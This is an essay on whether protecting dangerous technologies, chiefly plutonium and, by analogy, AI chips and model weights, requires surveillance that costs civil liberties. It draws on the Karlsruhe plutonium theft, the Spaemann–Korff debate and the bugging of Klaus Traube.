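# Physical Security, Surveillance and Civil Liberties in the Control of Dangerous Technologies

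## What is total physical security, and which liberties could it cost?

Physical security is the protection of a site, material or device against theft, sabotage and attack. A few technologies need more than the locks and insurance that are enough for most property, because one successful theft could kill a very large number of people. The states and companies that hold these technologies rely on guards, alarms, inventories and checks on staff. Much of this protection depends on surveillance, the systematic collection of information about people in order to detect or deter what they might do. It can therefore conflict with civil liberties, the rights that people hold against the state. In the United States this conflict became a public argument in the 1970s, over a plan to fuel power stations with plutonium. *Plutonium recycle or civil liberties?* (1974), an article in the magazine Environmental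 Action, answered "We can't have both". Proposals to control the chips and software behind artificial intelligence (AI) now raise the same question.

### A theft at Karlsruhe

From 1971 to 1990 a pilot plant at Karlsruhe, in south-west Germany, reprocessed spent reactor fuel to separate out the plutonium and uranium. By 2000 contractors were dismantling it. One of them, whom the official record calls Herr M., took home a contaminated cloth and a small tube with a plutonium residue. He had worked there since late 1996 and was known for careful work. German law requires a reliability check before anyone works in a nuclear plant, and his had found nothing, according to the *Abschlussbericht zum WAK-Nachsorgefall vom Juli 2001* (2002) by the state's environment ministry, the Ministerium für Umwelt und Verkehr Baden-Württemberg. The theft came to light through a routine yearly urine sample he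 gave in March 2001. The laboratory had a result in June, and a second sample confirmed plutonium in his body in July. A court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison.

To rule this theft out, the plant's managers would have had to know M.'s intentions, what he carried at every exit, and something about his partner, who cleared the objects out of his flat after he telephoned her. More digging into his past might have found nothing, since there may have been nothing to find. Investigators could not establish his intentions even after a confession and a trial. M. said that he wanted to show the management the gaps in its controls, but the ministry thought his statements contradictory and closed its inquiry without settling the motive. The managers would also have had to know his intentions continuously, because a man who is reliable in 1996 may not be in 2000. Since nothing marked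 M. out beforehand, they would have needed to know all this about every other worker too.

The case is a poor test of how well states guard material for bombs. M. took nowhere near enough for one, and the authorities had relaxed protection of the building in 1998, after the operators removed the nuclear fuel. Sellafield, in north-west England, is a harder case. *United Kingdom plans to immobilize civilian plutonium* (2025), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, reports that Britain had 140.9 tonnes of separated plutonium in its custody at the end of 2023. International guidance calls for the strictest protection of 2 kilograms or more, and the British stock is about 70,000 times that amount. To rule out every theft, Britain would have to be sure that each 2-kilogram portion is secure for as long as the stock exists.

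M. was an insider, a person with authorised access who could misuse it. Guarding against outsiders as well means knowing about more people, who may never have applied for a job at a plant. *The Non-State Adversary*, a 1977 chapter by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, includes among the possible adversaries people who might steal a weapon, steal material to sell or ransom, or buy material from smugglers.

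### Total and adequate security

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguishes safety from security, though it concedes that the line is not exact. Nuclear safety covers proper operation and preventing accidents, while nuclear security covers preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or other unauthorised intentional acts. M.'s urine test was a safety measure, meant to catch workers who were slowly taking in small amounts of radioactive material, and it happened to expose a security failure.

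The distinction matters because the two fields can measure different things. In safety, an engineer can write risk as

$$R = \sum_i p_i C_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of a sequence of events and $C_i$ is the harm it would do. Pumps and valves fail at rates that one can observe or model. In security, the IAEA notes, likelihoods can hardly ever be quantified, because they depend on what people decide to do. Nobody has a failure rate for Herr M.

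In these terms, total security means that the chance of success, $p_i$, is zero for every possible attack. Adequate security means protection that someone has judged good enough. It leaves a residual risk, which remains after all required protection and which the public is expected to bear. Since nobody can calculate that risk with confidence, planners tend to define "good enough" by describing the attackers to be stopped. *Policing Plutonium* (Ayres, 1975), a law-review article on the American plutonium plan, quotes an official study that proposed protection against fifteen highly trained men, up to three of them insiders. The risk of an attack by a larger group, or by one with more than three insiders, would then be part of the residual risk.

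Officials who choose their words carefully seldom promise more than this. After Karlsruhe, the ministry said it aimed to make a similar theft harder in the long term. In *Freiheit und Sicherheit* (2022), a German collection of essays on freedom and security by Pauer-Studer, Conze and colleagues, the historian Eckart Conze treats absolute security as unattainable and says this is exactly why pursuing it has such political force. Officials can't use an unattainable aim to decide when to stop.

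### What the monitoring is aimed at

Monitoring costs liberty in very different amounts depending on its object, and five objects cover most of what follows.

Total physical security starts with protecting the places where dangerous materials are kept. Diamond (1981), a newspaper reporter writing in a law review, listed the American requirements for nuclear sites: barriers, detection and alarm systems, surveillance, and deadly force when necessary. At Sellafield, armed police guard the plutonium, and storing it costs the taxpayer more than £70 million a year, according to the BBC's *UK to dispose of radioactive plutonium stockpile*. These defences can be lethal to an intruder, but they reveal almost nothing about anyone else. The exception is the camera at the gate, which also records people protesting there.

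Materials and devices can be monitored with little effect on people, at least while they are in storage. Weighing a can of plutonium and sealing its lid reveals nothing about the private life of the person who filled it. Nuclear safeguards, the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections used to verify that no material has gone to weapons, are largely monitoring of this kind. Monitoring intrudes more when people carry the device with them, because tracking a phone, for example, also reveals where its owner goes.

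Monitoring can also target employees directly. Ayres describes a fuel plant at Cimarron, Oklahoma, where Kerr-McGee made workers take lie-detector tests. The questions covered whether they belonged to the union, had ever talked to newspaper reporters, had taken part in "anti-nuclear activities" or had had an affair with a colleague. The company demoted workers who refused and moved them to menial jobs. Ayres doubted that anyone could tell whether an affair made a worker more likely to steal plutonium. He thought employers might ask anyway, because with stakes this high even a tiny gain in protection seems worth having.

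A know-your-customer check requires the supplier of a product or service that could do harm to establish who a customer is before providing it, as a bank does before opening an account. A company that rents out AI chips could do the same before letting a stranger use ten thousand of them. For most honest customers, this means some paperwork and a record on file, but a customer with a good reason for anonymity, such as a dissident, loses more.

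The last object is the whole population. Ayres's example, a 1975 forecast rather than an actual event, is a search for stolen plutonium. Well-enclosed plutonium is hard to detect from a distance, so the police would have to go into buildings and cars, perhaps across a whole city, without reason to suspect most of the people inside. The search would affect people who never chose to have anything to do with the technology.

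Further down this list, the measures generally affect more people and become harder to refuse. A worker can in principle take another job and a customer can go without, but a resident of a searched city has no such choice. The measures don't steadily become more intrusive, however, since the questions at Cimarron went further into people's lives than most checks on customers would.

### Which liberties, and what kind of harm

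The philosopher Herlinde Pauer-Studer, in a collection by her and her colleagues, describes civil liberties as rights of defence against unauthorised state interference. The main ones at stake here are privacy, association, protest, movement, fair treatment at work and freedom from arbitrary search. A company often does the questioning, as at Cimarron, in an industry where the state sets the security rules.

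Weak protection can also reduce liberties, though later and all at once. Ayres expected that a theft could bring martial law, and someone who lives under the threat of a stolen bomb isn't fully free. Conze recalls that Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian reformer, saw security as a condition of freedom as well as a limit on it. Courts in many countries handle the conflict between security and liberty with a proportionality test, which asks, among other things, whether a milder measure would have worked.

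"Loss of liberty" also lumps together several harms that call for different remedies.

The plainest harm is exposure, in which others learn what a person had reason to keep private, even if they mean no harm. After the small theft in Karlsruhe, SGD Süd, the regional authority across the state border, measured contamination in the homes of M.'s neighbours and relatives, at three workplaces and on a children's playground. SGD Süd (2002) reports that its staff repeatedly had the contents of the neighbours' vacuum-cleaner bags tested and that a two-year-old boy from next door had a body scan for radioactivity. The purpose was to protect these people's health, and none of them was under suspicion.

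Expecting to be watched can deter people from speaking out or protesting. A worker at Cimarron who knew they would be asked about reporters had a reason not to call one, even about a leaking pipe. This harm is difficult to measure because it consists of things people did not do, such as making a call or attending a meeting.

When thieves are rare, a screening test can flag far more innocent people than thieves. In an invented example, 10 of 100,000 workers would steal if they could, and a test flags nine of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the honest workers. It then flags about 5,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in 500 of those flagged are would-be thieves. To catch the tenth, the examiners would normally have to lower the threshold for suspicion, which would flag even more innocent people. Pursuing total security creates strong pressure to do this.

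Finally, surveillance data gives power to whoever holds it. Ayres worried that critics could be dismissed on respectable pretexts to silence them, and that the government could use wiretaps against political opponents. He thought judicial control offered little protection, since American courts refused none of the 816 applications for wiretap warrants in 1971 and five of 860 in 1972. Those figures alone don't show whether the judges were lax or the applications were good. But even if today's officials keep their promises to be careful with the data, their successors could misuse the files they leave behind.

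### Plutonium, chips and weights

How much of this a state needs depends partly on what it is trying to protect. The physical properties that matter most are how scarce the thing is, how easy it is to count, and how easy it is to copy.

Fissile material, chiefly plutonium and highly enriched uranium, can sustain the nuclear chain reaction in a bomb. It is scarce because making it takes industrial plants. Ayres argued that small private groups could not build these, and that lack of plutonium was the main obstacle to a home-made bomb. Thieves cannot copy the material, so any theft reduces the stock, which its owners can weigh to within a margin of error. Owners can also change the material's form. In January 2025 the British government decided to turn its plutonium into a stable solid for burial. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Plutonium Disposition Strategy* (2025) gives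 as one reason that indefinite storage would leave the security risks to future generations. Such a measure slowly reduces the need to watch people. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *UK achieves first plutonium milestone* (December 2025) announced the processing of the first of some 400 cans of residue, with many decades of work on the full stock still to come.

AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, which make up most of the work of training and running an AI system. The capacity they provide is called compute, and it is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The most advanced chips are scarce, because very few factories can make them, and they are countable objects that can carry serial numbers. In those respects they resemble plutonium. Unlike plutonium, they are ordinary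 commercial goods with mostly harmless uses, and people can use them over a network from another continent, so knowing where a chip is does not establish who is using it or for what.

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing, and recovering one copy doesn't prove there are no others. Training a leading model is expensive, so its weights can be scarce at first, but only while they are kept secret. Counting protects plutonium fairly well and chips to some extent, but it is nearly useless for weights. Guards have to control access instead, which again affects employees.

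### Two claims to test

One claim is that total security needs intrusive monitoring, and the other is that adequate security does too. Monitoring is intrusive here if it extends beyond a person's dealings with the dangerous thing into their opinions, friendships or private life, or if it covers people who have no dealings with it.

People tend to treat the two as the same. *The Setting*, published in the same 1981 issue as Diamond's article, describes the high priority of security in nuclear power as "inherently hostile" to the American tradition of civil liberties, without distinguishing between levels of security. The German philosopher Robert Spaemann also linked the protection of nuclear technology to the loss of liberty.

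The claim about total security is plausible, and the questions that Karlsruhe raises point towards it. But it may matter less than it seems to, because Ayres thought it probable that no system, however restrictive, would stop every theft. If so, a country could give up its liberties and still lose the plutonium. If total security is unattainable, the liberties it would require are mainly a reason not to attempt it.

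Policy depends on whether the claim about adequate security is true. The claim is false if guards, hardened buildings, good accounting of materials and narrow workplace checks can meet a reasonable standard without questions like those asked at Cimarron. Much depends on who sets the standard, and on whether it stays the same after the first serious theft. Karlsruhe is only one small case, but it is slight evidence against the claim. The inquiry into M.'s background found nothing, while a narrow medical test taken by every exposed worker identified him, about half a year late.

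## What did Robert Spaemann argue about nuclear technology?

Robert Spaemann was a German Catholic philosopher who opposed nuclear power from the 1970s until after the Fukushima accident of 2011. His central question was whether the people who want a technology may impose its dangers on everyone else. He developed his argument in a 1979 essay, *Technische Eingriffe in die Natur als Problem der politischen Ethik* ("Technical interventions in nature as a problem of political ethics"), which dealt with both nuclear fission and genetic manipulation. *Nach uns die Kernschmelze* ("After us, the meltdown") (Spaemann, 2011) reprints the essay with several later pieces and adds a foreword that takes a stricter position.

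### Side effects and consent

Every action has consequences beyond the one intended. Spaemann separates those that people want as a means from those they merely accept. An air force destroys a barracks as a means to victory, and accepts the destruction of the houses next door because its bombs are not precise enough to spare them. Contaminated farmland would likewise be a side effect of generating electricity. The operator doesn't want it, but accepts the chance of it by running the reactor.

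Spaemann thinks people who harm only themselves do nobody an injustice, though they may still neglect a duty to themselves. Once a side effect falls on others, those affected can ask whether it is *zumutbar*, meaning whether they can reasonably be expected to put up with it.

The simplest test would be to ask everyone affected and go ahead only if they all agree, which Spaemann calls the anarchist answer. He thinks it is partly right, because free people decide for themselves how much things matter to them. But it would give everyone a veto. A neighbour could stop anyone from building a house merely by saying that it spoiled his well-being, and a ban on all action would be a worse imposition than most side effects. The veto would do no harm if people's wishes happened to fit the available resources, or if everyone cut their demands back to a fair share. He thinks history has shown that wishes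 and resources don't naturally fit, and that few people have the virtue to cut back voluntarily. Moreover, children and people not yet born can't give valid consent.

A constitutional state therefore asks people to agree on a procedure instead of on each decision. They accept that a parliament or a court will decide, and the state enforces the result against the losers. Spaemann accepts this answer, on conditions. Debate must continue after the decision. The losers must obey, but nobody may demand that they admit they were wrong, and their arguments must be able to change the procedures later, so he writes that framework decisions must be reversible. The majority has the last word only because no one else can show a higher authority, and he denies that a vote can settle religious conflicts or basic questions of conscience. Finally, anyone who finds the outcome intolerable must be free to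 emigrate with their property. Otherwise their staying can't count as acceptance, just as an innocent prisoner owes no loyalty to the prison's management.

Nuclear power meets these conditions only in part. German majorities were able to reverse the decision to run reactors. *Grundlagen der Kommissionsarbeit* (2015), a draft report by Germany's nuclear waste commission, the Kommission Lagerung hoch radioaktiver Abfallstoffe, traces the changes. A law of 2002 limited how much electricity each plant could still produce, and a new majority extended the plants' lives in 2010. In 2011, after Fukushima, parliament shut eight reactors and set 2022 as the end date for the rest. But no majority can undo the waste. Emigration offers little protection against a danger that crosses borders, and it can't help someone who will be born beside a waste store in the year 4000.

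Even a perfect procedure leaves out the people who can't take part in it. Spaemann holds that every member of the species has human rights. If only those who could understand and claim rights had them, whoever drew up the test would decide who qualified, and nobody's rights would be safe. Future generations also have a claim, as a matter of fairness. People alive today can act only because earlier generations left them room to, and they owe the same to those who come later. So there must be limits on what one may impose, whatever the voters agree to.

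Spaemann does not expect each engineer to work out these limits alone. Anyone who had to consider all the long-term consequences of an action, and of every alternative to it, would never act. Institutions have to decide which side effects an individual is responsible for, so much of the duty to later generations falls on the state.

### A bet with someone else's life

Spaemann describes one such limit in the 2011 foreword. He writes that extra safety measures make a catastrophe less likely, but that only giving up fission rules it out. He acknowledges that people board planes even though planes crash, but he sees the nuclear case as different because no reduction of the risk, however large, can entitle anyone to turn one region of a small planet after another into a death zone. The waste commission quotes him as holding that the risk will never be zero, and that using nuclear energy would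 be responsible only if it were.

Spaemann illustrates his argument with someone in desperate need who bets their child's life. He argues that this is irresponsible even if the odds of winning are 99 to 1, since nobody can know that the improbable won't happen tomorrow. That reason alone is weak, because it applies to every flight too. The example is persuasive because the parent risks someone else's life, and the child can't agree to the bet. Repeating the bet also increases the risk. A parent who made it 69 times would have an even chance of losing the child, since $0.99^{69} \approx 0.5$, and a country with reactors renews its bet every year, though at much better odds.

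Spaemann also argues that people today are wagering the habitability of parts of the earth for millennia to keep up their standard of living, since split atoms perhaps come to rest after 25,000 years. (That figure is close to the half-life of plutonium-239, after which half of it still remains.) In his view, the present generation must hand on the basic resources of life undiminished, but it doesn't owe later people happiness, which they must see to themselves.

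This is stricter than Spaemann's 1979 essay, in which he granted that failing to act often has consequences as far-reaching as acting, and sometimes worse ones than acting wrongly. The example of the bet leaves out what happens to the child if the parent refuses. If the need that drove the parent to gamble also threatens the child, refusing is a risk too, and someone has to compare the two risks.

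### From accidents to surveillance

Spaemann's argument rests on accidents and waste, so it would stand even if nobody ever tried to steal plutonium or commit sabotage. It is unclear whether he also believed that protecting nuclear technology destroys liberty. It is safer to credit that claim to critics who plainly made it, as in *The Setting*, or to the writer Robert Jungk, who warned of a "nuclear state".

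Joseph Ratzinger, the theologian who later became Pope Benedict XVI, came closer to joining the two concerns in a 1982 essay, reprinted in English by the Catholic magazine New Polity (2022). He does not name surveillance, sabotage or nuclear power. He starts from tutiorism, the doctrine that one must always choose the option that most surely complies with the law. The Catholic Church condemned it as a general rule in the 17th century but kept it for cases where another person's salvation or rights are at stake. Ratzinger concludes that people have to take some risks with their own lives to make anything of them, but should be guided by security when the danger falls on others. This fits Spaemann's contrast between the passenger on a plane and the child in the bet.

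Ratzinger then argues that people developed technology to be safer from nature, and so freer. A technology that leaves them less secure and less free therefore defeats its purpose. He thinks large technical systems can easily do this, because everyone comes to depend on a few central installations and loses power to whoever runs them.

One can combine these ideas into a single argument, though it is a composite and goes beyond what Spaemann is known to have held:

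1. Nobody may impose a danger on others without reasons that would hold for them too, including children and people not yet born.
2. No such reason can justify risking that whole regions become uninhabitable for thousands of years, however low the probability.
3. While a country uses nuclear fission, an accident or an attack could do this, and no protection brings the probability to zero.
4. Bringing the probability of a successful attack close to zero takes intrusive monitoring of workers and the public.
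5. A free state may not impose that monitoring.
6. A country that renounces fission escapes both the danger and the monitoring.

The country must accept the residual risk, accept intrusive monitoring, or renounce the technology. If all six premises are true, only renunciation is permissible.

The three options overlap. A country that accepts intrusive monitoring still bears some risk, because even perfect vetting would not prevent an accident caused by an earthquake. Anyone who holds Spaemann's standard of zero risk must therefore reject monitoring as a solution, regardless of its effect on liberty. People who would accept a small risk can choose among many combinations of risk and monitoring between no monitoring and a police state. The three-way choice is hardest for someone who would accept a tiny risk but nothing larger.

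The opening premise is the easiest to accept, because critics and defenders of nuclear power agree that endangering people who have no say requires reasons. They disagree about which reasons are good enough.

### Korff's case for weighing the risk

Wilhelm Korff, a theologian in Munich, thought one could judge nuclear power only by comparing harms. *Kernenergie und Moraltheologie* (Korff, 1979) started from a request for his opinion on a reactor planned at Wyhl, on the Upper Rhine. The book came out in the same year as Spaemann's essay and takes a rival position, but it is not a reply to him.

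Korff relies on a Catholic rule for actions with one good and one bad effect. In a shorter essay, also called *Kernenergie und Moraltheologie*, he argues that one may accept a bad side effect if one doesn't want it for its own sake and if it is less bad than what would follow from not acting. On his view, building reactors is legitimate if a country can't otherwise meet its energy needs and if nuclear power is less dangerous than doing without it, a comparison that Spaemann's bet leaves out.

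Korff adds that, other things being equal, a merely probable harm is preferable to a certain one, a smaller to a greater, a shorter to a longer, and a harm to few people to a harm to many. Other things are not equal between coal and nuclear power. Coal smoke is certain to harm people while a meltdown is only possible, which favours the reactor, but radioactive contamination can last far longer than smoke. The rules don't specify how much extra duration a lower probability is worth.

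For the probabilities, Korff used a German government study of August 1979. Its authors expected a core to melt about once in 10,000 years of running a reactor, and thought that more than 99% of such accidents would cause no immediate deaths. In the worst case they considered, 14,500 people would die at once and up to 104,000 more from cancer and leukaemia over 30 years, but they expected this only once in two billion years. Multiplying harm by probability gives

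$$\frac{14{,}500 + 104{,}000}{2 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.00006 \text{ deaths a year.}$$

A planner who adds up harms in this way will hardly notice the worst case. Korff also cites an estimate that a coal plant is 500 to 2,500 times as dangerous to its neighbours' health as a nuclear plant of the same size.

Much then depends on whether one trusts the figures. Korff reports that the accident rate could be ten times higher than the central estimate. He expected about a thousand reactors worldwide early in the 21st century, and at the higher rate one would melt down every year. Spaemann complained that people blamed each accident, from Three Mile Island to Fukushima, on unlucky coincidences and refused to learn from it. The waste commission quotes a similar doubt from Angela Merkel, then chancellor, who told parliament in June 2011 that Fukushima had called into question the reliability of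 such probability analyses.

Korff allowed that rejection would be compelling in one case, if the harm had no limit and could not be responsibly calculated. He thought nuclear power was not such a case, since even a severe meltdown would be a terrible but limited evil. Spaemann's death zones are also limited, at least in area, but he thinks losing a region for millennia is already too great a loss to gamble on.

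Korff's method is weakest when applied to attacks. He acknowledges that the 1979 study left out deliberate destruction, which is probably the greater danger overall. An army could destroy a reactor with accurate conventional weapons, and terrorists might do so if they had the expertise. As with other deliberate acts, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of such an attack, so Korff's calculation has no figure for what is probably its largest item. A paper published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, concludes that the phrase "residual risk" has lost its original meaning. Korff responds to the danger of attack by pointing to other dangers that people live with. Armies attacked dams in the Second World War, and the dam disaster at Longarone in Italy killed more than 2,200 people in 1963, yet hardly anyone wants to abolish hydroelectric power.

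That comparison shows that people tolerate unknown risks, not that they should. Still, an unknown probability is not a good argument for Spaemann's standard either, since it could be very low. In its 1978 ruling on the Kalkar reactor, Germany's Constitutional Court expected citizens to bear some residual risk.

### The risks of doing without

The demand for zero risk is hard to apply if the alternatives to nuclear power could also be catastrophic. As early as 1979, Korff wrote that carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas hung over humanity like the sword of Damocles and that no technology could prevent its release. A changed climate could also make regions uninhabitable for a very long time. Applied consistently, a ban on any chance of such a loss would rule out coal as well as fission, and a country with no safe source of energy would have no permissible option.

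Spaemann answers that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the one discovery humanity needed had turned up exactly when it was needed. He thinks that people find ways out of a crisis when they are forced to, and that the availability of nuclear power removes this pressure. By 2011 he saw alternatives emerging. He accepted that nuclear power might serve as a transition to them, but wanted the transition to be as short as possible, even at a drastic cost in money and prosperity.

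The growth of alternatives to nuclear power has strengthened Spaemann's position. Korff approved of nuclear power only if it was absolutely indispensable. He thought it was, because he saw little prospect for large wind plants and calculated that a big solar power station would need 80 square kilometres of collectors. Wind and solar power have since become ordinary large-scale sources of electricity. By Korff's test, which he said people must keep repeating, the case for fission is now weaker than it was in 1979.

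The transition away from nuclear power is a harder problem for Spaemann. A country that closes reactors while it still has coal plants may burn more coal in the meantime. *Kirche, Kernenergie, Klimawandel*, a statement by the Forschungsinstitut für Philosophie Hannover, insists that nobody should discuss nuclear power apart from climate change, though its main concern is the larger move away from a way of life that uses up resources. Sacrificing prosperity also affects people who never agreed to it. Korff was thinking of a world of eight billion people, many of them poor, whose energy needs had to grow. It is easier to justify some loss of comfort to people in Munich than a continued lack of electricity to people in a poor country.

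A weaker rule survives these objections. One shouldn't gamble with something other people could never get back if a less dangerous option would meet the same need, even if it is considerably more expensive. This rule still excludes a good deal, but what it excludes depends on the alternatives, so it can't replace the comparison Korff wanted.

By the 1990s, the Leipzig philosopher Christoph Hubig thought the debate had reached a dead end between Spaemann's ethics of duty, which treats some acts as bad in themselves, and the weighing of goods and harms. In *Ressourcenverbrauch und Technikhinterlassenschaft*, he argues that principles don't translate directly into decisions, because people can use the same principle to defend opposite policies. For example, everyone may agree to keep options open for later generations and still disagree about whether a changed climate or a store of nuclear waste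 would restrict those options more. Hubig wants "priorities instead of principles", decided case by case. He concludes that approving great risks and demanding rigid renunciation are equally unjustified.

Hubig is right that the principles leave a lot undecided, but his picture of Spaemann fits the 2011 foreword much better than the 1979 essay. The essay's demand for reversible decisions is close to Hubig's own wish to keep options open. By that standard, the two sides aren't equally at fault. A later parliament can allow reactors again, as the German one did in 2010 when it extended their lives, but nobody can undo the production of spent fuel. Giving up nuclear power loses this advantage only where it leads to other irreversible damage, such as more carbon dioxide in the air. Hubig also supports Spaemann on one point of fact, writing that comparisons between nuclear and solar power were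 poor because they ignored how far solar technology would have come with the same funding.

### Does protection mean watching people?

The premise about monitoring is the weakest of the six. Monitoring people, for example through background checks on reactor staff, helps mainly against theft and insider sabotage. It doesn't help against some of the attacks that worried Korff, such as missile strikes, for which a state needs stronger buildings, air defence or fewer reactors. Even for theft and insider sabotage, how intrusive the monitoring has to be is a question about the nuclear industry's record, which moral philosophy can't answer.

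The next premise, that a free state may not impose such monitoring, is too strong if it allows no exceptions. Democracies limit privacy and free movement when they have good enough reasons. An absolute ban would also clash with Spaemann's limit wherever dangerous material already exists. Britain, for example, has already made its plutonium. If protecting this stock well enough required intrusive monitoring, the government could not follow both a rule against ever risking a catastrophe and a rule against ever monitoring intrusively. Someone who refused to weigh one rule against the other could not tell the government what to do.

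Spaemann's remarks on memory suggest an objection to relying on monitoring that is unrelated to liberty. He doubts that in 10,000 years there will be a technical civilisation that still knows what these dangerous places are. He writes that the great migrations at the end of antiquity were enough to make people forget much of what the Greeks and Romans had known, and that nobody today knows how the builders of Stonehenge raised its stones. Guards and inspectors can protect waste only while the institution that pays them exists. Korff trusted later generations to be as careful and inventive as the present one, but he also assumed that they would inherit its technical culture.

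### A ban also needs inspectors

A country that renounces nuclear power must still guard its waste, so renunciation does not fully escape the dilemma. The waste commission notes that shutting down Germany's reactors did not end the country's nuclear problem, because no country had yet found a way to store highly radioactive waste safely. Spaemann wrote about waste storage himself in a paper on the ethics of final disposal, which Germany's environment ministry published (BMU, 2003).

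The method of disposal affects how much guarding nuclear waste needs. Hubig describes a conflict between sealing a store completely and leaving it accessible so that later generations can repair it or treat the waste with better methods. Leaving it accessible preserves their freedom to decide differently, as Spaemann's condition of reversibility requires. But thieves could use the same entrance as repair crews, so someone has to watch it. Sealing the store reduces the need for guards but makes mistakes much harder to correct.

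A ban also has to cover other countries if it is to rule out the catastrophe. Wyhl is close to the French border, and a German law can't close a French reactor. If several states agree to give up fission, each will want to know that the others have done so, because engineers will still know how to build the plants and a secret bomb would be worth more if nobody else had one. The agreement would need inspectors, whose work would be simpler in one way, since any enrichment plant they found would be a violation, whatever its purpose. It might also be more intrusive, because a cheater would hide the plant and inspectors would have to search places that no one had declared. Today they can do much of their work by checking declared material at known sites.

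Spaemann opposed giving nuclear weapons to the West German army. Years later, when NATO planned to station new missiles in Europe, he turned against the peace movement. He explains in the foreword that the weapons were already there, so the question had become how to lower the risk of war rather than whether to accept them. He thought an American monopoly would be as dangerous as a Soviet one. In this case he did compare risks, because the danger would have remained if only one side gave up its weapons.

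Renunciation still has an advantage, though a smaller one than claimed in the composite argument. A country that stops separating plutonium has no new material to guard, fewer shipments to escort and, in time, fewer workers to vet. But it still has to guard its existing material, even if it never builds another reactor.

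## Did nuclear power bring the surveillance its critics predicted?

In the 1970s and 1980s, critics of nuclear power predicted specific losses of liberty, and enough time has passed to check most of the predictions. This requires evidence of what governments and companies later did, so Spaemann's premises about risk and consent don't help here.

Many critics predicted surveillance in a plutonium economy, where the power industry routinely separates plutonium from spent fuel and puts it into new fuel. Others expected similar surveillance with any large fleet of reactors. Evidence from a country like the United States, which built the reactors but not the plutonium economy, can refute only this broader prediction.

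### Plutonium or reactors?

Ayres began with the physical difference between spent fuel and separated plutonium. The plutonium in spent fuel is mixed with waste so radioactive that a thief would need massive lead containers to handle it. One person can carry separated plutonium in a light airtight container, and recycling gives thieves new opportunities to steal it from stores, lorries and fuel factories. Ayres conceded that nuclear companies had operated for two decades without seriously threatening civil liberties. *Findings on Plutonium*, a collection of excerpts compiled by the campaign group CCNR, quotes an American assessment that also expected the threat of theft to emerge only with recycling or with reactors that burn highly enriched uranium.

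Ayres expected that, before any plutonium was stolen, employers and the government would investigate workers' "character, associations, and loyalty". Congress had authorised such investigations in 1974. He also expected the police and intelligence services to use informers and wiretaps against groups that might want plutonium. The Rosenbaum Report, written for the Atomic Energy Commission, called infiltrating such groups the most important part of intelligence work, but the commission's own draft assessment of plutonium recycling did not mention covert surveillance.

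Ayres expected citywide searches after a theft, and he thought judges would allow them because they had already accepted similar reasoning. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court let building inspectors obtain warrants for entire areas, without grounds to suspect any particular house, because no other method was likely to find the hazards. A judge who accepted that argument for fire risks could hardly reject it for a stolen bomb. Ayres therefore wanted Congress to consider the loss of liberty before it licensed recycling, because afterwards the danger would be real and each new measure would seem compelling.

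People at the time expected a very large nuclear industry. According to *The Non-State Adversary*, early projections were that the United States would have 2,000 reactors and a plutonium workforce of more than a million in 2020. By 1977, official planners had cut the workforce estimate to at most 20,000 people in jobs that needed security clearance in 2000.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission, paid for studies of the problem. John Barton, a Stanford law professor, wrote one in October 1975. In another, finished the same month, the lawyers Timothy Dyk, Daniel Marcus and William Kolasky proposed that the NRC choose the least restrictive measure that would solve each security problem. They wanted it to consider how many people a measure affected, how often, and whether the same invasion of liberty would probably happen anyway.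 The last consideration also helps in judging the critics' prediction, because surveillance could have grown as they expected for reasons other than nuclear power.

In Britain a similar warning came from Sir Brian Flowers, a physicist who had worked on the country's nuclear weapons and civil reactors. He chaired the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution when it examined nuclear power. In *Concerns About the "Plutonium Economy"*, Flowers (1976) feared that surveillance would grow insidiously as the amount of plutonium grew. The commission worried most that a serious incident might show the need for a degree of surveillance that people found unacceptable, when the country already depended on plutonium for its electricity. This was not a case against reactors as such. *What did British nuclear report really say*, an American industry commentary, even described the commission's verdict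 on nuclear power as generally a clean bill of health.

Robert Jungk's objection in *Der Atom-Staat* (1977) was much broader. He denied that "atoms for peace" differed in principle from atoms for war. He argued that mistakes, strikes or sabotage at nuclear facilities could do so much damage that managers would want workers as dependable as machines, and the state would watch everyone who might interfere. Some of his worst examples came from the reprocessing plant at La Hague in France, but his argument also covered ordinary reactors and their waste. Because the waste stays dangerous for thousands of years, he expected it to be guarded for that long.

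American critics often combined the fears of sabotage and theft. *The Setting* lists reactor sabotage next to the theft of bomb material, and predicts that in an emergency the constitutional protections against arbitrary searches and forced self-incrimination "would probably evaporate". Diamond worried about what would happen if nuclear power became the main source of energy. Fifth Estate's *Nukes and Civil Liberties* (1977) warns of a "nuclear police state" that would use both attacks on plants and stolen material as a pretext.

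Alexander Roßnagel, a German legal scholar, turned such fears into a legal method in *Bedroht die Kernenergie unsere Freiheit?* (1983) and *Radioaktiver Zerfall der Grundrechte?* (1984). He asked what security system a technology would need decades later and how much freedom people would still have under it, whereas a court asks whether one measure is lawful today. He was pessimistic because almost any measure can look proportionate when a theft could kill thousands. Each measure could be legal, yet together they could leave people with rights they hardly dared to use. He was thinking mainly of an expanded industry with reprocessing plants and breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they burn.

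### The bugging of Klaus Traube

Klaus Traube was the managing director of Interatom, the German company developing a plutonium-fuelled breeder reactor at Kalkar. He had left-wing friends, and through a lawyer he had met Hans-Joachim Klein, who took part in the attack on the oil ministers' conference in Vienna in December 1975. The Verfassungsschutz, West Germany's domestic intelligence service, feared that terrorists might exploit Traube's knowledge and access.

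Time magazine called the suspicion a chilling problem for the authorities, since Traube knew how to build an atom bomb and might have passed secrets to his friends. It linked those friends to the hijacking of an Air France plane to Entebbe in June 1976, but the service had already bugged his home by then, so the hijacking can't have been the reason for the bugging.

Agents entered the house in the winter of 1975–76 and hid microphones, in an operation code-named "Müll" (rubbish). The interior minister, Werner Maihofer, had approved it, according to the German weekly Jungle World, but no judge had. The ministry relied on a clause in the criminal code that excuses an otherwise unlawful act if it averts a greater danger. The microphones produced no evidence that Traube had helped terrorists, but he lost his job because the service had told his employers about its suspicion.

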